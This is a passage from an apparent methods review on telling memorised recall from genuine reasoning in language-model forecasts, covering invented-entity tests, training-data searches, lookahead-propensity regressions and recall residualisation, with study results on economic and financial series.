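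Giving the model a false clue can be more informative than removing a true one. Jia also attached dates that were five and a half years off to real economic data. Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts followed the false dates, with a gap between crisis and calm months that was 49.5 points larger when the months were sorted by false date than by true date. Accuracy can fall for many reasons when a clue is removed, but a forecast that follows a false date must draw on what the model associates with that date. That may be a general memory of the period rather than recall of a particular figure.

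### Swapping in invented entities

The evaluator can also replace a name with an invented one instead of hiding it, and supply all the information the question requires. A model should do equally well on both versions if it reasons from that information. If it relies on stored facts, it should do worse on the invented version, and some of its wrong answers should match the real-world facts.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, built such pairs from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program. An AI agent drafted 12 questions and answers about each text, but human reviewers had to step in on almost half of them. The team then made ten versions of each text, replacing the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. Each version had to stay coherent, so if a text reported 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead,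 the new numbers also had to add up. The team searched the web and Wikipedia to confirm that the invented names didn't exist.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly on the factual versions and 92.30% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%. For reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models in the study did significantly worse on the fictitious versions.

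However, the models' mistakes don't look like recall. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed one of these reasoning questions, it gave the real-world answer only 2.0% of the time, and the other models did so between 1.0% and 3.2% of the time. Familiar names apparently make a text easier to reason about without supplying the answer, so a drop on invented entities doesn't prove recall. The low rate doesn't show that models reasoned their way to the factual answers either, because a model gives the same answer there whether it reads the text or remembers the fact.

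Replacing only some of the entities can lower accuracy by itself, because the partly changed text contradicts what the model knows about the names that remain. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of the entities, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest.

The text given to the model also determines whether recall can appear in its answers. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, wrote short texts about ordinary people and put the names of 995 public figures in them. They asked three models to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone, or to answer "cannot determine". When the text contradicted the celebrity's real details, no model gave the real ones. When the text left the details out, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation in 17.0% of cases, age bracket in 14.9% and country in 6.8%. For example,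 it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when given a sentence about long walks and a vegetable garden. It never supplied such details for invented names.

Of the 359 details that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without support, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so an evaluator who only checked them against the facts would have marked nearly all of them correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot determine" every time. If an evaluator gives an invented company new revenue figures, a model may copy them from the text. Leaving the figures out and comparing the answers for the real and invented names is a better test of memory.

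Invented names have to be unfamiliar, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Wang and Song also gave the models names alone and asked whether they recognised a specific person. Some names were synthetic, unrelated to the celebrity's but matched on region and gender. Others were near misses, one edit away from the celebrity's name.

| Model | Claimed to recognise a synthetic name | Linked a near-miss name to the real celebrity |
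|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.9% | 95.3% |

Some claims in the middle column may be true. Wang and Song excluded names of well-known people, but a synthetic name could still belong to someone obscure. The near-miss figures call for more caution, because changing "Apple" to "Appel" barely disguises the name. Still, recognition didn't often affect the labels, since near-miss names led GPT-5.6 Luna to supply remembered details in only about 1% of cases. An evaluator can ask the model in a separate call whether it recognises each invented name, and replace any for which it answers yes.

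### Searching the training text

Some developers publish the text they trained a model on, so an evaluator can sort the questions by whether the published value appears in that text and compare the two groups' match rates. A much higher rate for the values that appear suggests recall. But those values also tend to belong to better-known companies, which a model may be able to estimate more accurately, so the two groups should cover companies of similar fame and size.

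Infini-gram, a search index for very large collections of text, takes about 30 milliseconds to count how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used it to search the training data of two open model families, OLMo 2 and Pythia, for sentences from books. The paper treats each count as a minimum, since the search misses copies that differ by even a quotation mark or line break. The OLMo index also omits the text from a short final stage of training.

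Figures are even easier to miss, because Apple's revenue might appear as "$394.3 billion", as "394.3bn" or in millions as "394,328". Searching for just "394.3" also finds unrelated uses of the number. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) ignores matches shorter than five words when searching for songs and books, because short phrases often match by chance. For a figure, the evaluator should search for every likely format and check that the surrounding text is about the right company and year. If nothing turns up, the evaluator can search for another fact from the same accounts to see whether the collection contains those accounts in some other form.

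Finding the value doesn't prove that the model recalled it. *WinoWhat* (2025) searched a model's training data for sentences from WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The model's performance showed no visible correlation with the length or frequency of the longest matching phrase. The format in which a value appears may also matter. Busch and colleagues speculate that models memorised boiling points because many independent pages print them as plain text, whereas the solubility values mostly circulate in data files.

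Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, and open collections are only a substitute. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on tasks resembling invented languages, searched eight open collections for 19 strings from its prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, between one and four times. The paper concludes that direct recall is implausible, but acknowledges that such searches can't prove the models never saw the rules.

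An invented example shows how much a failed search should count. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a closed model's training data contain a value. If they do, open collections contain it too 70% of the time, and if they don't, 10% of the time. Not finding the value then lowers the probability to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

That reduction is useful, but it falls well short of ruling out recall. The search is even weaker evidence if the value comes from a subscription database, which a developer may have licensed but an open collection probably lacks.

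### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Telling the model to answer as if it didn't know the outcome takes less work but is only partly effective. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had fully worked, the models would have done no better on questions from before their cutoffs than on questions from after them. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because heavy news coverage makes knowledge of political events harder to suppress.

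*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* asked models to predict past values, first without a date and then told to assume that today was the last day of the month before. In both versions, the model also had to say whether it already knew the outcome.

| Model | Claimed to know, without and with the date | Correct, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
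| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

With the instruction, three of the four models almost stopped claiming to know the answers, but accuracy hardly changed for any of them. When given the date, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers to questions from before its measured cutoff as predictions, and 82% of those were correct. Its accuracy on questions from after the cutoff was 39%. In a forecasting test on past events, most of those recalled answers would have been mistaken for forecasting skill.

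Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it recalled the answer. Li and colleagues checked chains of thought for references to anything after the imposed date. Models trained specifically to reason avoided such references 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the others, yet the gap between their scores on earlier and later questions was larger (0.097 against 0.067). In one obvious leak, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. It cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments and gave a probability of 100%. Most leaks were harder to spot, and a model can present a remembered outcome as a sensible forecast from historical averages.

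The instruction isn't a valid check because neither a drop in accuracy nor the lack of one shows whether the model recalled the fact or reasoned its way to it. The proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues implies that nobody can tell from the outside what the model would have said without the memory.

Instructions can still be useful for other purposes. When Wang and Song added a reminder that the person in the text was not the famous namesake, GPT-5.6 Luna stopped supplying remembered occupations, ages and countries altogether. But in that task the model could answer "cannot determine", and the evaluators knew the correct answer in advance. A forecaster has to give a number, and the evaluator can't see whether a remembered outcome influenced it.

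## How much of a forecast is recall: economic and financial figures

Researchers in economics and finance have tried to measure how much recall influences a language model's forecasts. Their data suit the task because thousands of dated figures have a single published value. They first showed that a model recalls these values, then tested whether recall affects its forecasts, and then tried to estimate how much of the forecasts' accuracy comes from recall. The evidence is strong for the first step and much weaker for the last.

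### What GPT-4o recalls

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one figure at a time, giving it only the name of a series and a date. The dates ran from January 1990 to February 2025, so some fell after the model's October 2023 cutoff. The table shows the average size of its errors.

| Series | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
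| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| Dow Jones index, daily | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| S&P 500 index, daily | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite index, daily | 1.8% | 20.5% |

An average error can imply a minimum exact-match rate. The government publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place, so if GPT-4o answered in the same form, every wrong answer was off by at least 0.1 percentage points. An average error of 0.03 points then means at least about 70% of the answers were exactly right.

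A high average error over a long period can also include years of exact recall. GPT-4o's error for the monthly change in US payrolls averaged 66% before the cutoff but 0.00% from October 2014 to September 2023, so it must have given the first published figure almost every time for those nine years. For the earlier years, the average error works out at about 90%, close to the 97% after the cutoff. But the model probably had approximate recall of the older figures, because months in which payrolls barely changed inflate these percentages, and it got the direction of change right in 94% of all months before the cutoff.

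If the prompt already supplies a good estimate, the size of the error is weak evidence of whether the model recalled the figure. When GPT-4o was given the S&P 500's closing levels for the previous two days, its errors were almost as small after the cutoff as before it. However, its answer was on the correct side of the previous day's close 81% of the time before the cutoff and only 54% after it. The pattern was the same for monthly returns, where the prompt supplied no such estimate. The errors were about as large before the cutoff as after it, but the model got the direction right in 85% of the earlier months and in five of the 12 later months it answered.

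Recall of share prices varied between companies. From 2014 to the cutoff, the average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest fifth. Over the whole period before the cutoff, the average error was 0.4% for Meta but 36% for Apple, and a lack of news about Apple can't explain the difference. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that older prices are diluted in the training data. Stock splits may be another cause, since Apple split its shares several times in that period and Meta never did. GPT-4o's prices for Apple were 35% too low on average, which would happen if the model gave split-adjusted prices and the researchers compared them with unadjusted ones.

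### Recognising masked companies and dates

A model can sometimes recall what happened to a company even when the text leaves out the company's name. Lopez-Lira and colleagues took the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors, and replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders such as "number_e". GPT-4o still named the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call, and in at least 85% of calls by four other large technology companies. In a broader sample, the rate was 66% for large companies and 31% for small ones. The model was worse at identifying dates, giving the right quarter and year for 93% of Apple's calls but less than 7% of the calls by each of the other six technology companies.

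One of the calls came from Ethan Allen, a furniture maker. The masked text mentioned order backlogs, a retail network, design centres and a large contract, and GPT-4o correctly identified the company and the quarter, the first of 2018.

A model can recognise a company from text it has never seen. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o named the company 21% of the time when the headlines came from before its training cutoff and 29% of the time when they came from after it (on 133 groups of headlines). It was probably inferring the company from the kind of business described. The danger for an evaluator is that a model that has inferred the name can then recall how the company's shares moved.

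GPT-4o identified the company much less often from a single masked headline. For the largest tenth of companies, it was right 7.5% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for a random guess, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

Models can also recognise dates. The team showed GPT-4o the front-page headlines of *The Wall Street Journal* with the dates removed. It gave the exact date for 47% of the days before the cutoff and 8% of the days after it. The 8% is a useful baseline because it suggests how often the date can be worked out from the headlines alone.

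The team also told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 when predicting GDP growth. When only the system message (the standing instructions given before the user's question) contained this rule, the average error was 0.11 points up to 2010 and 0.05 points afterwards. When the question repeated the rule, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its error on the other 13 was 0.59 points. Because of the non-identification problem, the larger error doesn't show that the model had stopped using information from after 2010.

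### A famous series and its siblings

A model might give accurate figures for the past because it is good at estimating plausible numbers, not because it recalls them. Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, tested this by comparing similar series, some much better known than others. The Fama–French factors are monthly return series that finance researchers use to explain share prices, and all are free to download from the same website. The best known is the market return, which is how much US shares earned above the interest on Treasury bills. The other five are differences in return between groups of shares, such as small companies minus large ones, or recent winners minus recent losers (momentum).

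Kotawala gave each model, without tools, the name of a factor and a month, and asked for the return as a percentage. The table pools three random samples of 40 months between 1963 and 2022.

| Model | Market return: correlation with truth | Market return: within 0.25 points | Small minus large: correlation | Momentum: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
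| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | −0.02 | −0.13 |

Monthly market returns have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so a model that always gave the average would be within 0.25 points about 4% of the time (0.4 × 0.5/4.5). The top three models are that close far more often. In Kotawala's first, smaller samples, no model came within 0.25 points in more than 15% of months for any related factor. General skill with numbers would not explain such a large difference between the market return and the related factors.

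Even so, a correlation of 0.99 doesn't prove that Opus recalled the Fama–French market return. The S&P 500's return also correlates at 0.99 with the market return, and news reports quote it every month. When Kotawala asked Opus for the S&P 500's return, all 40 answers were within 0.25 points. Opus could therefore have inferred a figure close to the market return, without having stored it, by recalling the S&P 500's return and subtracting the Treasury bill rate. This might also explain why Opus did worse on the other Fama–French figures, which have no close equivalent that is widely reported in the news. Exact matches to the published two decimals would be better evidence of recall than a correlation.

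Correlations from small samples can mislead. GPT-5.4's correlation on the market return rose from 0.70 in the first sample of 40 months to 0.94 in the pooled 120 months. Opus's correlation on the small-minus-large factor rose from 0.44 to 0.75, so "weak" describes recall on momentum better than recall on company size.

Kotawala found similar accuracy outside finance. Sonnet and Opus gave US unemployment within 0.25 percentage points for all 30 months tested, though this is easy because unemployment changes so slowly. Opus's answers for US temperatures had a correlation of only 0.45 with the actual figures, but four of the 30 answers were differences from the long-run average instead of temperatures. Without those four, the correlation was 0.995.

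Telling Sonnet to think step by step lowered the correlation between its answers and the actual market return from 0.98 to 0.78, and the share of answers within 0.25 points of that return from 34% to 15%. Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite for questions about single facts. Perhaps Sonnet began to estimate the return from events it remembered instead of retrieving the number. An evaluator should test with and without this instruction before concluding that a value isn't stored.

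Sonnet also couldn't use the values it recalled to compare months. When asked which of two months had the higher market return, it was right 52.5% of the time, no better than chance. A test made up only of comparisons would not have detected the recall.

### Accurate answers or none

Kotawala then asked Opus and Sonnet about the 14 months from January 2025 to February 2026, near the end of their training data. Opus answered for only 57% of these months and Sonnet for 21%, though both had answered for nearly every earlier month. The answers they gave still correlated with the true values, at 0.99 for Opus and 0.98 for Sonnet.

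If a question gives only a series name and a date, a model that estimates the answer would have about as much information for March 2025 as for March 2015, so it would either answer both with large errors or decline both. A model that recalls the answer can give only the values it has memorized. Near the end of its training data, where there is little text about recent months, it answers accurately for some months and gives no answer for the rest.

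Opus answered for only eight months, though that is enough to make a correlation of 0.99 unlikely to be chance. Sonnet answered for only three, and three pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.98 by chance about one time in 16. These months were also not clearly after the models' training data ended. Anthropic lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Opus 4.7, and the accurate answers are evidence that the figures were in its training data. The result shows that recall becomes sparser near the cutoff, but it can't be used to estimate how often answers would match by coincidence.

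The pattern also depends on how often a model declines to answer. Kotawala invented five factors, such as the "Gleason-Zeta volatility-conditioned residual factor", and asked eight models for the factors' monthly returns. The three Claude models declined all 180 questions. The five models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta gave a number for 295 of 300. GPT-5.4 would probably have given figures for the recent months whether it knew them or not, so for such models the evaluator has to look at the size of the errors.

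Token probabilities can help distinguish recall from guessing when a model always gives a definite number. Kotawala used entropy to measure how widely GPT-5.4 spread its probability over possible first tokens. Entropy is zero bits when one token has all the probability. It averaged 0.21 bits for the market return, 0.78 for a related figure that the model recalled poorly, and 1.14 for invented factors. The model gave a definite number each time, but one first token was clearly the most probable only for the market return. Entropy measures something close to what the zero-width-range test tries to measure, without relying on the model's own report.

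### Values that a model ranks first but doesn't write

To measure how much memory such questions miss, Kotawala trained a small open model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on an invented series of 480 monthly values. Each month's value appeared 0, 1, 5 or 20 times in the training text. In one test, the model had to write the value. In the other, Kotawala checked whether the model gave the true value the highest probability among several candidates, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

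| Mentions of each value | True value ranked first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 20 | 93% |

With 20 mentions, the model also wrote all 30 tested values exactly. With five mentions, the two tests gave different results. Over four training runs, the written answers had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the true values, but on average, ranking identified the true value well above chance. In the most successful run, the model ranked the true value first for 29 of 30 months but wrote it for only five, so an exact-match test would have put recall at 17%.

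When the model gave another value a higher probability than the true one, it was usually the value for the month before or after. The model had stored the numbers but did not reliably match them to the right months. Sampling more answers would not necessarily reveal this, because a model can keep writing the neighbouring month's value. For a closed model that doesn't disclose its probabilities, the nearest substitute for comparing them is a multiple-choice question with neighbouring values among the options. Kotawala warns that training a small model on invented data differs from the way large models learn, so the size of the gap may be different in large models.

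### Does recall reach the forecast?

A model may have stored an outcome without using it when it reads a news story and makes a forecast. Gao and colleagues test for this by measuring recall and forecasting separately. They take the recall question from the Kodak example, with its answers "up", "down" and "unknown", and define the lookahead propensity (LAP) as

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

where each P is the probability the model gives to that answer. A LAP near 1 means that the model acts as if it knows the outcome, and a LAP near 0 means that it answers "unknown". LAP doesn't depend on whether the remembered direction is correct. To check that, they use the difference P(up) − P(down), which is positive when the model remembers a rise.

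In the forecasting question, the model reads a headline and decides whether it is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. To see how memory could affect this, suppose the actual return Y is the part that the news predicts, μ, plus a surprise ε. Gao and colleagues write the forecast F as

F = μ + γ × L × ε

L is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, and γ is how much of that memory gets into its forecasts. If γ is zero, the model forecasts from the news alone, however much it remembers. If γ is positive, the forecast contains some of the surprise, and more of it where L is high. So they use LAP in place of L and fit

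Y = β₁F + β₂LAP + β₃(F × LAP)

A positive β₃ means that forecasts predict returns more strongly where the model recalls more, which suggests that γ is positive.

For Kodak, the model put nearly all the probability on "up", so LAP was almost exactly 1. It also rated the headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", as good with full confidence. That forecast matches the recalled direction, but a reader with no memory of the event would also rate the headline as good, especially given the word "Triples". One case can't distinguish recall from reasoning, so the test needs many.

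Gao and colleagues applied it to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, using Llama 3.3 70B. They first checked whether answers to the recall question were related to actual returns. On days with above-median LAP, a certain "up" answer went with a next-day return 0.31 points higher than an answer with no remembered direction. On the other days there was no clear relationship.

In the fitted regression, each step up in the headline forecast went with a return 0.141 points higher when LAP was 0, and 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1, as for Kodak. The additional 0.162 is β₃, which is 3.6 times its standard error. In a second application, the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending two quarters later. β₃ was positive there too, but only twice its standard error.

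When the regression leaves out LAP, each step in the forecast is associated with a return 0.209 points higher. When LAP is included and set to zero, the figure is 0.141, so roughly a third of the apparent effect (0.068/0.209) is associated with recall. Gao and colleagues claim to detect only the sign of γ, not its size. The share is also uncertain because LAP was highest in 2020, when news moved share prices unusually far. Headlines may have predicted larger returns that year because the market reacted more strongly to news. The regression adjusts for each date's average return, but not for a stronger reaction to news on that date.

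The model of contamination has a gap as well. If a = γL and the surprises vary k times as much as the predictable part, the slope of returns on forecasts is

(1 + ak)/(1 + a²k)

With k = 100, the slope is 1 for an uncontaminated forecast (a = 0) and rises to about 5.5 at a = 0.09. It then falls to 2 at a = 0.5 and returns to 1 at a = 1, when the forecast copies the outcome. The test could therefore miss severe contamination. Gao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the slope never falls as LAP rises. Their headline forecasts take only three values, which limits how much they can vary and makes the problem less likely in their data.

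On 7,568 headlines from 2024, after Llama's stated cutoff, β₃ was no longer distinguishable from zero. This is limited evidence because LAP was below 0.0001 for every question, so the regression had almost no variation from which to estimate β₃. The drop in LAP is itself more informative. The headline forecasts still worked, and each step in the forecast corresponded to 0.436 points, more than in the earlier period. Either the model had real skill at reading headlines or 2024 was an easier year.

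LAP also began to fall well before the stated cutoff of December 2023. Conference slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) give yearly averages of 0.88 for 2020, 0.39 for 2021, 0.18 for 2022 and 0.016 for 2023. An evaluator who assumed the model remembers 2023 would find little recall to detect.

### Taking the recalled values out of a forecast

Recall residualisation tries to measure the share directly. The evaluator collects two numbers from the model for each date: a signal S, such as a forecast, and the value R that it recalls when asked outright. Fitting a straight line splits the signal into a part that follows the recalled values and a remainder u:

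S = cR + u

The evaluator then correlates u with the true values T. If the signal's accuracy came from recall, little correlation should be left. Kotawala summarises the loss as

LeakShare = 1 − corr(u, T)²/corr(S, T)²

Kotawala told Sonnet and Opus only which month it was and asked them to score how positive the mood in the US share market was. Across 77 months, Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the market return. After Kotawala removed the part of the scores that varied with the returns Sonnet recalled, the correlation was 0.02, for a LeakShare of 99.9%. For Opus, across 40 months, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.02.

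*Recall Residualisation* repeated the exercise on four public benchmarks with five leading models. Across the 20 combinations, correlations as high as 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less, and LeakShare was at least 0.97 in 19 of the 20. The study also tested models built for forecasting, which received the past values of each series instead of a date and a name. They did about as well as a simple rule that predicts each value from the one before.

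### Would an honest forecast survive?

A good estimate and a recalled value both track the truth, so removing one from the other may remove real skill. The algebra shows how serious this is. Suppose that a signal contains no memory at all, and has a correlation of ρ with the truth because it is a good forecast. The model's recalled values, collected separately, have a correlation of q with the truth. If the errors in the two are unrelated, the correlation left after residualisation is

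ρ(1 − q²)/√(1 − ρ²q²)

When recall is nearly perfect, q² is close to 1 and almost no signal is left, whatever its source. The table compares this prediction with Kotawala's results.

| Model | Recall (q) | Signal before (ρ) | Left after: observed | Left after: honest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

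A forecaster with the same skill but no memory of the outcomes would also have lost almost all of its signal, with a LeakShare of 99.7% or more. With 77 months, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.11, so the data can't distinguish a correlation of 0.02 from one of 0.04. The objection is correct, and when recall is this accurate, a LeakShare of 99.9% is not evidence that the signal came from memory.

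The same applies to the larger study. If recall had a correlation of 0.98 with the truth, a genuine forecasting signal that started at 0.93 would fall to 0.09. That study's specialised forecasting models provide better evidence. If past numbers allow only modestly accurate forecasts of a series, a model that scores 0.93 from a date alone has probably not forecast it.

Kotawala's mood scores came from training, since the prompt contained only a date and the model had no news to reason from. It is still unclear whether the scores came from the recalled returns or from something else the model had learned about the period.

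A signal built on recall should repeat the mistake in months when the recalled value is wrong, so those months can be used to test whether a signal depends on recall. Kotawala ran this test on 30 months between 1926 and 1965, for which the models recalled returns poorly.

| Model | Recall (correlation with truth) | Rise in score per point of true return | Rise in score per point of recalled return |
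|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.061 | 0.012 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.034 |

The scores followed the true returns much more closely than the recalled ones. If the recalled returns had no effect on the scores and varied as much as the true returns, the last column should be the true slope times the recall correlation, which is about 0.019 for Sonnet and 0.033 for Opus. The observed values are close to these. Kotawala suggests that the models used general knowledge of the period, such as the Depression and the Second World War. It is unclear whether they did the same for later decades, because the recalled and true returns for those decades are too similar to separate their effects.

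An evaluator who uses residualisation therefore needs a negative control. They could apply the same procedure to forecasts that can't contain the outcome, such as those that professional forecasters published at the time. If those forecasts also lose their skill when the evaluator removes the model's recalled values, the method is removing real skill. Comparing the model's forecasts for periods before and after its training cutoff avoids this problem, so the poor real-time inflation forecasts that Alam and colleagues collected from ChatGPT are easier to interpret than a high LeakShare.

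A forecast can also hold up when researchers control for recall. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o economic releases from 1996 to 2024, with the actual, expected and previous figures but no date, and asked whether each would strengthen the currency. Buying the currencies with the best news and selling those with the worst earned steady returns. Izadyar then built a "pure hindsight portfolio" from the currency returns that the model could remember, and found that the strategy's returns were unrelated to it.

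This control has the opposite weakness to Kotawala's. If GPT-4o recalls currency returns poorly, the hindsight portfolio removes very little, and a strategy that relied on some other memory would also pass. Izadyar's other checks make recall less likely. Asked for the year of each release, the model was right 5.6% of the time, compared with about 3.4% for a random guess among 29 years. Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. If recall had driven the results, GPT-3.5 should have done worse relative to GPT-4o in those two years, but the gap between the models didn't change significantly.
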